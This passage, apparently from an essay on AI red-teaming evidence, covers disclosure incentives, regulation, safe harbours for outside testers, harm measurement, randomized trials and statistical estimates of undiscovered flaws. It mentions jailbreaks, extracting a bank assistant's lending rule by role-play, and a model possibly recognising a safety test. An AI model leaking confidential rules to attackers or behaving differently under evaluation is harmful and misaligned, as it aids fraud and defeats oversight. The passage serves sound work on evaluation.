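Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish red-teaming results. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, note that limited transparency can spare a company bad headlines and lawsuits. A developer that publishes its failures may also look worse than a competitor that publishes none, even if its own model is safer, so developers have little reason to publish first.

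The danger of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the text of an attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold counts. The bank could report that its testers extracted a lending rule in 12 of 60 cases without telling a fraud ring how they did it. Feffer and colleagues make a similar point in their review about costs, which are fairly safe to publish and would help others plan their own tests. Counts still carry some risk, since attackers can use a high success rate to choose which product to try first. The reviewers also want reports to name the important risks that a team knowingly left untested, a list that would be useful to attackers as well as customers. Waiting until the developer has repaired the flaws would make the counts much safer to publish, but not the list.

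Outside reviewers could also see the confidential evidence and publish a judgement on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A bare statement carries little risk, but outsiders cannot learn from it what the reviewers found or whether the developer dealt with it.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a panel that would publish a summary. In the paper's invented example, a developer claims that its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 confidential prompts about weapons. The panel calls the claim "adequately supported under the stated scope", with three minor gaps. But the developer has not estimated its judge's error rate or considered that the model may have recognised the test. Either problem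 could change the conclusion, so readers would depend heavily on what the panel considers minor.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and document it. Developers that sign the code of practice published in July 2025 report on their evaluations to the EU's AI Office. They must publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The rules should therefore produce more data for regulators than for researchers.

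The main federal arrangement in the United States is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to it before they release it to trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the law blog Alston Privacy notes that the order disclaims any power to require a licence.

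Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a public test of hacking ability would show adversaries what the government can detect. But the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation suggests involving federally funded research centres that don't depend on developers' money. Even if the government published the results, they would mainly show what the models can do, and a model that is very good at hacking may have either strong or weak safeguards.

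The government has also published less of its other testing. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that earlier released its agent-hijacking tests, was a rare public source of such data. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which he asked the administration to let the centre publish its research where possible.

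The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had then declined to produce the key documents. The same month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

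California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut have passed laws on the most advanced models. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) summarises the duties in these four laws and in six similar bills. Large developers must publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents, and some states add audits. The summary lists no duty to publish attack success rates. The four laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so they are unlikely to produce statistics on ordinary failures such as a leaked lending rule.

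Congress may go further. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July whose full title mentions independent evaluation and reporting. It also cites an October Reuters report on a dispute over how much of such reviews to make public.

### Outsiders who can lose their accounts

If companies and governments won't publish their data, outsiders can run their own tests, but they need an account with the developer. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what a red team does, including jailbreaking. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at four companies. One was an artist who reported that the image generator Midjourney was reproducing other people's work, and whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended without warning or explanation.

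Testers in the United States may also face lawsuits under two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. It isn't clear how the first law applies to someone who only types an unusual prompt. But when OpenAI tried to get a New York Times lawsuit dismissed, it argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

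These risks affect which data exist as well as how many. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose milder attacks to avoid trouble, and that much of the published work concentrates on OpenAI's models and on Llama. Attacking a downloaded copy of Llama requires no account, which may be one reason Wan and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues both used Llama models in their experiments, although downloaded models are also cheap and easy to control. The evidence for these effects comes from informal conversations among Longpre's co-authors and their colleagues. Those conversations did not include people whom the risks had deterred altogether, so the real effect may be larger.

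Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments for developers. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a developer promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. These rules usually require testers to keep a flaw secret for an agreed period, often 90 days. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the developer also promises not to penalise these testers' accounts, and to restore any it suspends by mistake. Under the proposal, a developer couldn't be the sole judge of good faith.

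Criminals might claim to be researchers to gain these protections. The legal commitment proposed by Longpre and colleagues deals with this well, because protection depends on what a tester did, so someone who sold a jailbreak would lose it. The technical commitment is harder to design, because a developer has to decide whether to block an account before it knows how the person will use the answers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or that suspended researchers get an independent appeal. Advance approval is safer for dangerous subjects, but it could exclude people without the right connections, which is one of the problems the proposal is meant to solve. Neither commitment would protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

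Progress since then has been modest. OpenAI extended its protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protections. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if third parties do. A 2022 Justice Department policy shields good-faith security research from charges under the hacking law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that it doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

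CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* also reports that OpenAI selects the members of its network of outside testers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. It describes Anthropic's disclosure policy as well, which expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. This is sensible for a flaw in a database, where each further attempt could expose someone's data. Applied strictly to a model, though, it would let even a well-protected tester demonstrate a jailbreak once but not repeat it 200 times to find out how often it works.

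### Nobody counts the harm

Even complete test reports would not show that red teaming prevents harm. That would require comparing the harm done by red-teamed models with that done by similar models that were not red-teamed, and no such comparison appears to exist. All the leading developers test their models, so there is almost no untested group to compare against. The model's role in harm also often goes unnoticed. A bank may discover that a fraud ring has borrowed money but never learn that its own assistant told the ring what to write on the application.

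Most exercises stop well before that point. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that they end as soon as harmful text appears, without checking whether anyone could use it. Reports also rarely say what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. If the bank's lending rules are already on a public forum, extracting them from the assistant reveals nothing new.

Real attacks are poorly recorded too. Kaur thinks building a large public collection of them is a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Without such a collection, the bank can't tell whether people posing as researchers make up half of the attacks on assistants like its own or hardly any, so it can't weight its tests to match.

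Williams and colleagues probably came closest to checking tests against what happens after release, in a study that forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave. They also tested how well OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, worked for forecasting. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new model's release, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations with the new model predicted it 92% of the time.

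This is a reason not to treat a better score on hostile prompts as a forecast for ordinary users. It is only weak evidence against red teaming, since hostile prompts are meant to find rare and severe failures, which a sample of ordinary conversations can easily miss. Williams and colleagues counted answers that a judge model classified as misbehaviour. They did not track what users did with them, so the study doesn't link test results to harm.

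Other fields collect such data after release. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a US database of problems with medical devices. Its reports of failures that depended on patients' race led to new guidance on who should be represented in trials before release. A similar database for AI would need to record the model version and the safeguards in force so that incidents could be connected with tests. Calculating an incident rate would also require the number of uses, which the developer would have to supply.

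Outsiders with access to the models can already do some of this work, though their forecasts are weak. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 instead of 1.75. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less.

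### Drawing lots for repairs and products

A developer with a new filter could switch it on for a random half of its users and compare confirmed failures in the two groups. This is better than comparing the months before and after the filter is introduced, because failure rates also change for other reasons. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this.

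Withholding a repair the developer believes in from half the users would be wrong if the flaw were severe. For a milder flaw, a developer that already introduces changes gradually could randomly choose the order in which users receive the repair, with little extra risk. It could also compare two promising repairs by giving each user one of them.

Such a trial has to be large if failures are rare. By the kind of calculation Kaur used to compare two versions of a model, it would need about 370,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one failure in 10,000 conversations to one in 20,000. A large developer has that many conversations, but the bank probably doesn't.

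Testing the value of red teaming as a whole would require randomly assigning products to be red-teamed or to wait. For example, a company that sells red teaming and has 40 small clients waiting could pick 20 by lottery to go first. Six months later, before the other 20 are red-teamed, a new team would attack all 40 products without knowing which had already been red-teamed. The trial could also compare recorded incidents, but these are a less reliable measure because a company that has just been red-teamed knows what to look for and may record more incidents even if fewer occur.

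A trial of forty products could detect only a large effect. If the new team broke half of the untreated products, red teaming would have to cut that share to roughly one in eight for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But nobody would have to publish an attack, and the untreated clients would wait no longer than they otherwise would.

### Planting flaws

A team's ability to find flaws is easier to measure. A positive control shows whether testers can find one known flaw, and planting many flaws gives an estimate of how many real ones they missed. Suppose a colleague outside the bank's team plants 20 flaws of different kinds in a copy of the assistant. The testers find 15 of them, along with 30 flaws that nobody planted. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 30 are about three quarters of the real flaws, so about ten are still undiscovered.

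Real flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones, because somebody had to think of each planted flaw. If the testers found only half of the real flaws, there would be 60. The colleague can reduce this bias by copying flaws from past incidents, including some that took a long time to discover.

### What two teams can estimate

Nobody has to plant anything if two teams test the same assistant separately. Suppose the first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws there are, its 30 flaws are 30% of the total:

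estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that the two teams work independently, so that a flaw found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. It also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Even if both assumptions hold, the usual 95% interval runs from about 65 to 130 flaws, because the two teams found only 12 flaws in common.

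Neither assumption is likely to hold for language models. Testers read the same papers and try the same well-known jailbreaks. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues noted that testers short of time kept returning to areas where harmful output was easy to get. Two such teams would find many of the same easy flaws and miss many of the same hard ones. Suppose the assistant really has 200 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find:

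| | 20 easy flaws | 180 hard flaws | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team finds | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Second team finds | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Both find, on average | 9.6 | 2.4 | 12 |

The teams report the same numbers as before, so the formula still gives 100. But 142 flaws remain undiscovered, over three times the estimated 42. A flaw that neither team has the skill to find doesn't affect the calculation, so when two similar teams test a model, the estimate is better read as a rough minimum.

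The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on fraud and the other on privacy, they will find few of the same flaws. The overlap also depends on what counts as the same flaw. If the first team gets a lending rule by posing as a researcher and the second by posing as a journalist, the bank may count one flaw or two. A stricter definition that leaves only four matches raises the estimated total from 100 to 300. The bank should settle the definition before it sees the results, and it must not repair anything until both teams have finished.

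A second team of four experts would cost the bank about $56,000, by the earlier estimate. The bank could instead split its existing team into two pairs, each with a security tester and a specialist, and keep the pairs from sharing findings until the end. This costs almost nothing extra, though each pair will find fewer flaws than the full team would. The two specialists, a fraud investigator and a consumer-credit lawyer, would also need to work from the same list of harms. Otherwise the pairs may find different flaws only because they looked for different harms.
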